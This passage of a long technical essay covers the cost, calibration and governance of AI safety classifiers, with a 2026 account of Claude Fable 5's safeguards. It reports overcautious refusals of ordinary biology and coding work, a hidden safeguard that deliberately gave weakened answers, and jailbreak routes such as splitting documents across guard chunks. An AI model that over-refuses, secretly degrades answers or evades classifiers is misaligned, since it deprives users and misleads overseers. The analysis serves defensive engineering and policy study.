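The first stage accounts for 77% of this compute, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. A probe uses almost no compute, so the final system uses about 0.055. Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives 7.9, which matches the reported eightfold reduction. The match is so close that the researchers may have calculated their figures in the same way, instead of measuring them on a running service.

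The reported threefold reduction in compute from updating the larger classifier alone doesn't fit the other figures. It would bring that classifier's compute from 150 down to 50, and the formula would then give 21.7 for the cascade with two classifiers and 2.75 for the final system, both about a fifth below the values in the table. Using 64 instead of 50 would match both values, so the reduction was probably closer to 2.3-fold, or the threefold figure has a different basis.

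On that reading, the computing cost fell about 43-fold between the exchange classifier and the final system. Newer models and better software account for a factor of 2.3, and keeping 94.5% of the traffic away from the larger classifier accounts for the remaining factor of 18. This is well below the hundredfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report for a similar cascade on stored conversations, which would require the probe to send only about 1% of traffic to the larger classifier.

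The calculation also suggests that the scope for further savings depends on the type of first stage. In the cascade with two classifiers, even a first stage that never sent on a harmless request could save less than a quarter of the computation, because the first stage itself uses so much. With a probe, the second stage accounts for almost all the computation, so halving the share of requests the probe sends on nearly halves the total. *PGuard* notes that Google's probes for Gemini send on less than 10% of traffic. Because a probe uses very little computation, that would require at most a tenth as much as running the second check on everything.

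### Overhead relative to the model

The figure of 3.5 is easy to misread. It means 3.5% of the cost of the older safeguard, not 3.5% of the cost of running Claude. If the older safeguard added 23.7% to the model's cost, the new one would add

$$0.035 \times 23.7\% \approx 0.8\%$$

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the absolute figure as about 1%, consistent with this estimate. If the imaginary service spent $10,000 a day running its model, the older safeguard would add $2,370 and the new one about $100. Both percentages are Anthropic's own.

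A guard's percentage overhead also depends on the model it protects. A guard that adds 23.7% to one model's computation would add less than 5% to a model that needs five times as much computation, and more than 100% to one that needs a fifth as much. To compare guards, an operator needs each guard's computation per token, or overheads measured with the same model.

The overhead depends on how busy the server is. When *PGuard*'s developers ran a server at full capacity, adding a second large guard model raised the total computing cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the model alone. This is more than the doubling that Krishna and colleagues found for a guard of the same size, probably because some guards also write out their reasoning. Earlier modules that read the model's own activations added 4% to 18%, and the version of PGuard that did best on text added 3.6%. Apart from Krishna and colleagues'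 result, these figures come from PGuard's developers, who had a reason to make the alternatives look inefficient, though they tested everything on the same chip.

### Memory

A guard model occupies memory even when idle. Its weights usually take two bytes per parameter, so a guard with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB for its weights alone, the figure Li and colleagues list for WildGuard. *PGuard*'s weights take between 0.03 and 0.41 GiB on each chip, but some versions need up to 2.7 GiB more while processing a request.

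The extra memory leaves a server less room for conversations. Most of the chip's memory holds the model's weights and the stored calculations of the conversations in progress. *PGuard*'s developers set aside 90% of the memory for these two purposes in the simplest version, but 80% in the versions that keep a memory of earlier tokens. If the weights took up half of the chip's memory, the space for conversations would fall from 40% to 30%, and the server could handle a quarter fewer at once. The reported overhead doesn't include this loss, because the developers gave the unprotected model the same reduced share in each comparison. The smaller space may not have mattered with eight requests at a time, but it could on a full server.

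### Long conversations and long documents

The cascade formula counts requests, but longer requests take more compute to check. If a probe sends on 5.5% of conversations and these are three times as long as average, checking them takes about 16.5% as much compute as checking everything. This could easily happen, because a long conversation gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

Agents make the problem worse because each call usually includes the whole history of the task. If the first call has 1,000 tokens and each later call adds another 1,000, a guard that starts from the beginning each time reads 1,275,000 tokens over 50 calls, although only 50,000 of them are new. Storing the guard's calculations for the earlier text avoids most of this work. Cunningham and colleagues say this kind of caching makes it practical for the exchange classifier to read the answer alongside the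 request. But the stored calculations take up memory, and each new call has to go to a machine that still has them.

With a very long document, reading time can account for most of the delay a guard adds. If a guard read 20,000 tokens a second, it would need 45 seconds for a 900,000-token input like those in Google's tests. If it had to finish before the frozen model started, the user would wait the full 45 seconds. If the two ran in parallel, the guard might add no delay, because the frozen model would probably take even longer to read the same text. Some guards can't take inputs this long, so the operator has to split the text into pieces. An attacker could exploit this by putting a harmless-looking instruction in one piece and the material it refers to in another.

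### Running a second model

A separate guard is another service for engineers to run, and its fixed costs can be larger than the cost of its computation. In the imaginary service, checking a million requests a day at 180 ms each takes 50 hours of processing. If each copy of the guard handles one request at a time, the service needs at least three copies, and more at busy hours. If a probe sent only 5.5% of requests to the guard, the guard would work for less than three hours a day and one copy would be enough. Reducing the share further would save nothing unless the chip had other work to do. A service with 10,000 requests a day would keep the same guard busy for only 30 minutes a day, so it would do better to share a guard with other services or pay for one by the request.

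The operator also has to decide what happens when the guard fails. If the guard is available 99.9% of the time and the service refuses every request it can't check, the imaginary service would refuse about 1,000 requests a day because of outages, twice as many as Anthropic's final system would refuse on the same traffic. If the service lets unchecked requests through, an attacker only has to wait for an outage, or cause one by overloading the guard. In a cascade with a probe, the probe runs inside the model's own server, so the service can act on the probe's score alone while the second stage is down, using a threshold chosen for that situation.

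A module that reads activations avoids much of the delay and computation of a separate service but needs more work on the serving software. Before any optimisation, one version of *PGuard* reduced the number of tokens the server could write per second by 3.3% to 4.9%. The developers cut this loss to between 0.9% and 1.1%. Stopping the server from waiting for safety scores helped most, more than halving the loss on all three models tested. For training, Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations each time they trained a probe than to store and reload such a large amount of data.

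They also found that faults in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is. Each added stage brings more connections, time limits and settings that can fail in this way. Engineers therefore have to test the complete path of a request, including what happens when a check is slow or gives no answer, and repeat these tests whenever they change the software to make it faster.

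## Setting the threshold and handling flagged requests

Once a module is running, the operator must choose the threshold and decide what the service does with a flagged request. These choices are best made together, because a lower threshold is easier to justify when a false alarm only means a slightly weaker answer for the user.

### Rare harm and false alarms

The imaginary service receives 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones a day. A module that catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones raises 95 correct flags and about 500 false alarms, so about five in six flags are wrong. If the false positive rate were 0.38%, the module would raise about 3,800 false alarms alongside the same 95 correct flags, and about 40 in 41 flags would be wrong.

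If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of these that the module catches and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When harmful requests are this rare, the share of flags that are correct, $P$, depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, $f$. Catching every harmful request would add only five correct flags a day, while halving $f$ from 0.05% would remove 250 false alarms a day. For half of the flags to be correct, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.0095%.

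A low share of correct flags doesn't prove that the threshold is too low. If a missed harmful request does damage $C_m$ and a false alarm does damage $C_f$, flagging a request is worthwhile when its probability $p$ of being harmful satisfies

$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the module should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The operator should judge a lower threshold by how many extra harmful requests it catches. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38% and the daily catch from 95 harmful requests to 98. The three extra catches come with 3,300 more false alarms, or 1,100 each. That would be well worth it if the three requests could help somebody build a biological weapon, but not if they were for insulting jokes.

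The operator usually can't read $p$ directly from the module's score. If a probe was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that an example from that data is harmful. In the imaginary service, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.2%. The operator can choose a threshold more safely by counting how many harmless requests score above it.

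### How small rates add up over a session

An agent may call the model hundreds of times during one task. If each call has a false positive rate $f$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in $n$ calls is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With $f = 0.05\%$ and 200 calls, the chance of at least one false flag is about 9.5%. With $f = 0.38\%$ it is 53%, so more than half of ordinary tasks of this length would be flagged. To keep false flags to 1% of such sessions, the operator would need a false-flag rate of about 0.005% per call.

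False flags within a session probably aren't independent, because each call usually repeats much of the same text. If a project contains a file that looks like malware, every call that includes the file may be flagged. The total number of false flags stays the same, but they fall on fewer users. In the extreme case, one session in 2,000 would have all 200 of its calls flagged, and its user couldn't work at all.

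The text that causes a flag may not come from the user. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 check everything the model reads, including its memory, files, search results and connected tools. An operator who runs agents should therefore measure the share of both calls and sessions that have a false flag.

### Calibrating on harmless traffic

To calibrate a module, the operator looks for the threshold that produces an acceptable false positive rate on real traffic:

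1. Draw a random sample of requests, complete with the system prompt and any files or tool results the module will see.
2. Run the module on the sample without acting on its scores.
3. Read the requests with the highest scores and take out any that really are harmful.
4. Set the threshold so that the chosen share of the remaining requests scores above it.
5. Check the rate on a fresh sample, then measure how many known harmful requests the module catches at this threshold.

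Skipping the third step would set the threshold too high. A sample of 100,000 requests from the imaginary service would contain about ten harmful ones, most of them near the top of the list. At a target rate of 0.05%, only 50 harmless requests belong above the threshold, so the harmful ones would take up a noticeable share of those places. Reading the top 60 or so requests to find them doesn't take long.

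Small samples give very rough estimates of the false alarm rate. If the module flags 5 of 10,000 harmless requests, the measured rate is 0.05%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.016% to 0.12%, or 160 to 1,170 false alarms a day in the imaginary service. With 50 flags in 100,000 requests, the interval narrows to 0.037% to 0.066%. If the module flags none of $n$ harmless requests, the upper limit is about $3/n$, so the operator needs 6,000 harmless requests without a flag to be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.05%.

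The rate of missed harmful requests is much harder to measure on real traffic. The module in the example lets through five harmful requests each day, among about 999,400 harmless ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests would have about a 5% chance of finding even one harmful request. The operator has to estimate the rate from a collection of known harmful requests instead, and these may differ from what attackers send.

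A false-alarm rate measured on general traffic can also be far too low for specialists. Suppose 1% of the imaginary service's requests come from biologists, and all 500 daily false alarms are on their requests. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but the biologists' rate is 5%. A biologist who sent 50 requests would have a 92% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. The operator should therefore calibrate on separate samples from the groups most likely to discuss sensitive subjects. A random sample of 10,000 requests would include only about 100 from biologists, so the operator has to collect more of theirs separately.

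### What to do with a flagged request

Refusing is the simplest response and gives an attacker the least help, but it leaves a harmless user with no answer. If an agent is partway through a task, refusing may also waste all the work done so far.

Asking for clarification gives harmless users a chance to explain, but attackers can explain themselves too. Suppose 90% of harmless users and 60% of attackers give a convincing reason. The service would then answer 450 of the day's 500 harmless flagged requests, but also 57 of the 95 harmful ones. Answering that many harmful requests might be acceptable for mild harms but not for severe ones.

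Asking the user a question is more useful when the answer changes the task itself. If somebody asks how to get into a locked account, the service can ask whose account it is and then explain the official recovery process. This doesn't work when an agent is running overnight and nobody is there to answer.

Anthropic says that falling back to a weaker model gives the user a far better experience than a refusal. If a fallback inconveniences harmless users a tenth as much as a refusal, the operator can accept ten times as many false alarms for each harmful request caught. But a fallback protects only against harms that the weaker model can't help with. The ideal fallback model is much worse than the main one at the dangerous task and nearly as good at everything else, which is hard to achieve when the dangerous task and harmless ones require overlapping skills.

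The service can also answer a flagged request and log it. This suits misuse that takes many requests, because the operator can recognise the pattern and close the account before the attacker finishes. It is a poor choice when a single answer could do serious damage. A log that contains only flagged requests will also miss an attack whose steps all score below the threshold.

Anthropic goes further and keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, both to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. The company says it will not use these data to train models. Retention can still hinder outside testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions.

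Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses, but they are slow. If each flag takes three minutes to review, 595 flags a day take about 30 hours, which is enough work for nearly four people on eight-hour shifts. At the higher false positive rate, the service would need about 24 people. Reviewers may also grow careless when at least five flags in six are wrong. Because nobody can review a request in the fraction of a second before an answer starts, the service has to refuse, fall back or answer in the meantime. Human review is therefore more useful for appeals, account suspensions and labelling examples for the next version of the classifier.

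An operator can combine these responses by using several thresholds. The service might log requests that score above a low threshold, send those above a higher one to a weaker model, and refuse only those above the highest. The operator needs to calibrate each threshold separately.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic has explained why it accepts so many false alarms from the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, and outside evaluators have measured some of the effects. At launch in June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model). Anthropic's applications notified users whenever Claude Opus 4.8 answered a request instead of Fable 5.

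Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. An ambiguous request might ask the model to find vulnerabilities in a program, which both defenders and attackers do. The classifiers block ambiguous and harmful requests, plus a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

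A wider margin reduces misses and also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. If a new wording gets a request only slightly past the classifier, the request probably came from the margin, so the attacker gains little. Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category, though it was judging its own system.

The margin was wide enough to catch ordinary questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and getting an answer from the weaker model. Fable 5 was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared.

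According to Anthropic, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues give for their newer system, because a session can contain many requests. If fallbacks were independent across requests, a 5% session rate would mean a rate per request of about 0.26% for sessions of 20 requests and about 0.026% for sessions of 200. The 5% also isn't a false positive rate, since it includes requests that Anthropic intends to block.

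### The August revision of the biology classifier

The biology classifier Anthropic introduced in August 2026 allows many more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what might cause a symptom. It also lets Fable 5 help more with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers gain much less.

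The classifier's new rules describe harmless uses in more detail. Unlike raising the threshold, this can reduce false positives without increasing misses. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use means useful for both good and bad purposes).

Anthropic reports an 85% cut in biology fallbacks, but its announcement doesn't give the rate of missed harmful requests before or after the change. Without those rates, readers can't tell how much of the cut came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a looser threshold that lets more harmful requests through.

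Anthropic published a result closer to a miss rate for cybersecurity. One of its external partners sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, each in a single message, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the launch post doesn't give the number of requests. If there were 100, zero compliance would be consistent with a miss rate of about 3%.

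LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested the next version, Fable 5.1, when it was released on 1 September. In 10,552 runs across LatchBio's benchmarks, the model refused every long task and nearly all tasks about biosecurity and drug development. On one benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Some refusals were intended, such as those on how viruses escape immunity. Others involved less obvious risks, such as assessing how a patient's genetic variants affect the response to a drug. The model never refused questions about laboratory animals such as mice and zebrafish.

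Many refusals came after the work had begun, typically once the model had produced about 1,900 tokens of output and executed four commands. In 40% of these cases, the model had opened a file in a format biologists use for single-cell data, which suggests that the data, rather than the user's question, may have triggered the flag. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model so that users don't lose the work already done.

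The software around the model also had a large effect on how often it refused. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time when LatchBio ran it through an agent program called Pi, but 16.8% through Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Opus 5, however, had refused more often through Claude Code than through Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. A false positive rate measured with one agent program may therefore be far off for another, even when the users and tasks are the same.

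The wording of a request can matter just as much. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, gave Fable 5 a programming task written like a report from a penetration test, an authorized attack by security experts on a system. Fable 5 failed all three attempts, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report. Three attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the case shows how a request to fix security holes can look like a request to exploit them.

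### What the evaluators measured

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models and had access to Fable 5 before its release, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. It separately reported fallbacks in 9% of tasks on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but only 2% on a test of realistic office work. The 8% is compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because science exam questions are not representative of what people usually ask.

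Fallbacks can change a benchmark score a lot or hardly at all, depending on the subject and on how the evaluator counts them. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives scores that include Opus 4.8's answers whenever Fable 5 refused. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also gives a second set from Vals AI that counts every refusal as a failure. The table shows both sets of scores, along with those from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

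| Model | Benchmark | Fallback answers included | Fallbacks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5 | Vals Index (overall) | 75.15% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1 | Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
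| Fable 5.1 | Vals Index (overall) | 67.87% | 66.85% |

The 37.6-point drop on GPQA Diamond means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered at least 37.6% of the questions, so Fable 5 must have refused more than a third of a standard science exam. The overall index barely moved because the refusals mainly affected a few benchmarks. A buyer who looked only at the index would not see how badly the model might serve a science department. The two index scores with fallback aren't comparable because Vals AI appears to have changed the index in between.

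A fallback lowers scores only slightly on exam questions that the weaker model can also answer, but it may lower them more on longer tasks. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 needed a fallback model on 195 of 262 tasks. The scores imply that 28 of the 67 tasks without a fallback succeeded (42%), compared with only 32 of the 195 with one (16%). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the success rates were 86% without a fallback and 70% with one, though only 23 tasks needed one. The flagged tasks may have been harder, so we can't attribute these gaps entirely to the weaker models.

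Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, shows a similar pattern. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The combined score was 22.0%, below the 24.0% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These pass rates would give a combined score of about 21% if Opus 4.8 had taken over on 35% of the tasks, so the figures probably cover slightly different sets of tasks.

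Newer figures don't yet show whether fallbacks are becoming rarer. In September, Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of Fable 5.1's output on the Intelligence Index. This is a share of tokens, while the earlier 8% was a share of tasks. If a model refuses a short question and answers a long one itself, the fallback share is much lower by tokens than by tasks.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a more direct comparison for Fable 5.2, which was released in November 2026. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, the model scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, scored 75.3%. For cybersecurity and protein design, however, the page gives scores only for Mythos, so customers can't tell how much of the underlying model's capability Fable will deliver in these fields. The page also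 doesn't give an overall fallback rate.

Most of Anthropic's own applications provide the fallback automatically, but a company that builds its own product on Fable has to set it up itself. Without it, a flagged request gets no answer. The company should also record which model wrote each answer. During the June tests, Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

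## Deciding who controls the module

A company that builds a product on Claude Fable 5 can decide whether a weaker model answers flagged requests, but Anthropic decides which requests to flag. Control of a safety module often splits in this way, because it consists of several powers:

- writing the policy, which means deciding what counts as harmful;
- setting the threshold;
- switching the module off, for everyone or for selected users;
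- seeing the logs of what users asked and what the module did;
- knowing that the module acted on a particular request.

The model's developer, the cloud host that runs it, the company that builds the product, the end user and the state can each hold some of these powers. One holder can undo another's work. If a hospital writes a careful policy on drug doses but its software supplier sets the threshold at 0.99, the module will enforce very little of the policy. The power to switch a module off is also of little use to a user if nobody tells her when the module has acted.

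### What administrators and product companies can change

The workplace chat service Slack lets the owners and administrators of a workspace choose one of three settings for the content filters on its AI features. "Default" is meant to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and illegal activity. "Maximum" adds filters against profiling individual employees, for example by their performance. "None" removes the content filters but keeps Slack's other protections, including those against phishing links and prompt injection. An administrator might choose "None" if the filters block staff from asking about company policy or searching for security information.

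The customer chooses between policies that Slack has written, and ordinary users can't change the choice. The people a filter protects may have no say either. For example, if a manager asks the AI to assess an employee's performance, the profiling filter protects the employee only if an administrator has chosen "Maximum".

A guard that reads a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, gives a product company much more control. The company writes the policy and can run the guard on its own machines, so it holds all five powers over that guard. But it gains no power over any safeguards that the model's developer runs behind the interface, so its own module can make a hosted model stricter but not more permissive. For example, a game studio could permit violent dialogue in its own policy, and the developer's classifier could still block it.

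### Looser safeguards for verified users

A classifier's input is the text of a request, which often doesn't show what the user will do with the answer. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A question about such a compound could come from a pharmacologist or someone planning a poisoning. In a verified-access programme, the developer checks who applicants are and what they work on, then loosens the safeguards for those it approves. Anthropic was already doing this by hand in 2025, examining whether applicants' organisations were legitimate and how well they protected information.

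Verification can greatly reduce false alarms without changing the threshold for anybody else. Suppose all 500 daily false alarms in the imaginary service fall on biologists, and a programme enrols the biologists who account for 80% of them. If the module stops flagging these users' harmless requests, false alarms drop to 100 a day. The module still catches 95 harmful requests a day, as long as no attacker gets into the programme. About half of all flags would then be correct, compared with one in six before.

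Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks |
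| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a penetration tester gets no extra help with biology.

Anyone who steals an approved account's credentials also gets its looser safeguards, so Anthropic requires members to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. The two higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. On Enterprise plans and in Anthropic's developer console, the customer's administrator decides which employees get access, but on the smaller Team plans every user gets it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

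OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers called Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, after approval an administrator still has to enable the access and, in the Codex coding app, the user also has to switch it on for the request. This keeps the standard safeguards in place for work that doesn't need an exception.

The access a customer needs also depends on how capable the model is. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Before Astra's release, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written rules on dangerous capabilities, covers how capable a model is but not who may use it.

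Removing a module may change less than a customer expects. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication and combining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, which removed the separate safeguards around the model. The model's own training still made it refuse almost all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

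Controlling the module therefore gave approved users almost no influence over the refusals in this test. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. Blue may help much more with ordinary defensive work, where the model refuses less often.

Many security workers wanted such exceptions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that all the leading models had been refusing their requests at high rates. One published comparison suggests that looser safeguards can also improve performance outside security work. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Fable 5.1, the same model with tighter safeguards, scores 55.8%.

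Biologists have had fewer options. Anthropic worked with the US government to set up a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives researchers access to Mythos 5.1 under safeguards meant for professional research. By September it had enrolled only its first participants. OpenAI limits its life-science programme to institutions that already have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls when selecting them. A capable researcher outside such an institution would have to work with the standard safeguards.

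Companies that sell products face another limit, because both cybersecurity programmes cover only internal use by default. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a member offers, and doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model. OpenAI forbids members to extend Daybreak to their customers and refers them to a separate partner programme. The reason is that a developer that has vetted a security firm knows nothing about the firm's customers. A start-up selling a security assistant therefore can't simply get looser safeguards for its users.

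Approved users still run into false positives, and Anthropic and OpenAI each judge complaints about the rules they wrote. In an e-mail to a member of its programme, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for contesting a block and promised that its team would review the case. OpenAI asks members of its programme to send its support staff the exact message and the request ID.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and July 2026

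On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Fable 5's users normally saw a notice when a safeguard acted, but one safeguard gave none. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this safeguard in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety testing. When Fable 5 detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests a day in the imaginary service. The company said the safeguard avoided helping the actors most willing to break its terms of use.

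Critics responded within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models by underhand means. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its own best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, complained that the policy would also hold back people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

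By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. It told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Disclosure addresses the complaint about secrecy, but not Howard's complaint that Anthropic was restricting its competitors' research while continuing its own.

Hiding a safeguard seems hard to justify when it works by giving people worse answers that look normal. The argument for hiding it is that an attacker who sees a notice knows the attempt has failed and can reword the request until the notice disappears. A weakened answer gives no such signal. But an expert can often test the answer and notice that something is wrong, while a less experienced user may build on it. Someone with a harmless request who doesn't know the answer was weakened also can't report the mistake or take the question to another model, so the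 developer loses many of the complaints it needs to find false positives.

The second dispute began on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the government's concern. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, but was not a general shutdown.

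But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The law firm suggests that developers and their customers consider whether they need their own checks on users' nationality.

Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. In its statement of 12 June, it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company objected to recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding, arguing that the same standard would halt almost all new releases if applied to everyone. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through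 a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had tried the same task on eight other models, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

This is good evidence that the reported answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because a technique that gets an easy task past a classifier might also work on a harder one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique capabilities, but the government had to decide before anyone had finished investigating. These descriptions of the government's position also come mainly from the company it was restricting.

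The programmer Willison (2026) called the order "nuts". By 15 June, cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift it, according to a headline in Poireault's magazine. An anonymous biologist, writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, thought Anthropic had partly brought the order on itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and called for government power to block dangerous models. The biologist feared that officials might one day require every model to have safeguards as broad as Fable 5's, which would block personal health questions and undergraduate coursework.

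The government first allowed Mythos 5 to return on 26 June, for a set of US organisations that, Poireault reports, operate and defend critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with officials on a new classifier for Fable 5. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

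The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique almost every time but flags more harmless coding requests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had complained even before the suspension that the model was too restrictive. Ending the dispute this way therefore made the model less useful for programmers with ordinary debugging questions.

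Two months later, Anthropic changed the restrictions again. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but still can't develop exploits for them. This permits much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Partly because of this change, Anthropic expects its cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code.

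The state's role has also grown beyond stopping a release. Anthropic has promised to let government partners test its most capable models and their safeguards before release. The US government also helps review every application for Specialized Access. These arrangements are more precise than a nationality ban, but they give one government considerable influence over a service used worldwide. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include others.

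### Who sees the logs

Anthropic began keeping Fable 5's traffic for 30 days partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. If an attacker spread 20 requests evenly over 20 days, the log would eventually contain all of them at once, but if he spread them over two months, it would contain only about half at a time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that stored traffic can also reveal when somebody has stolen a customer's credentials, because the account starts to behave differently.

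Retaining requests for 30 days reduces users' privacy. The imaginary service would always hold about 30 million requests, and a single breach could expose them all. Banks, hospitals and law firms may also face legal limits on who can read their documents. Anthropic admitted in June that the policy had hurt its relationship with customers.

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers to address this. The system separates custody of the logs from the power to analyse them:

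1. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials.
3. Flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

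Each of these protections is optional. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Wells Fargo's security chief as saying that the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic runs the detection. The Stack points out that customers still have to let Anthropic's systems monitor their use. Customers gain control over storage and human review, but Anthropic still decides what its systems look for.

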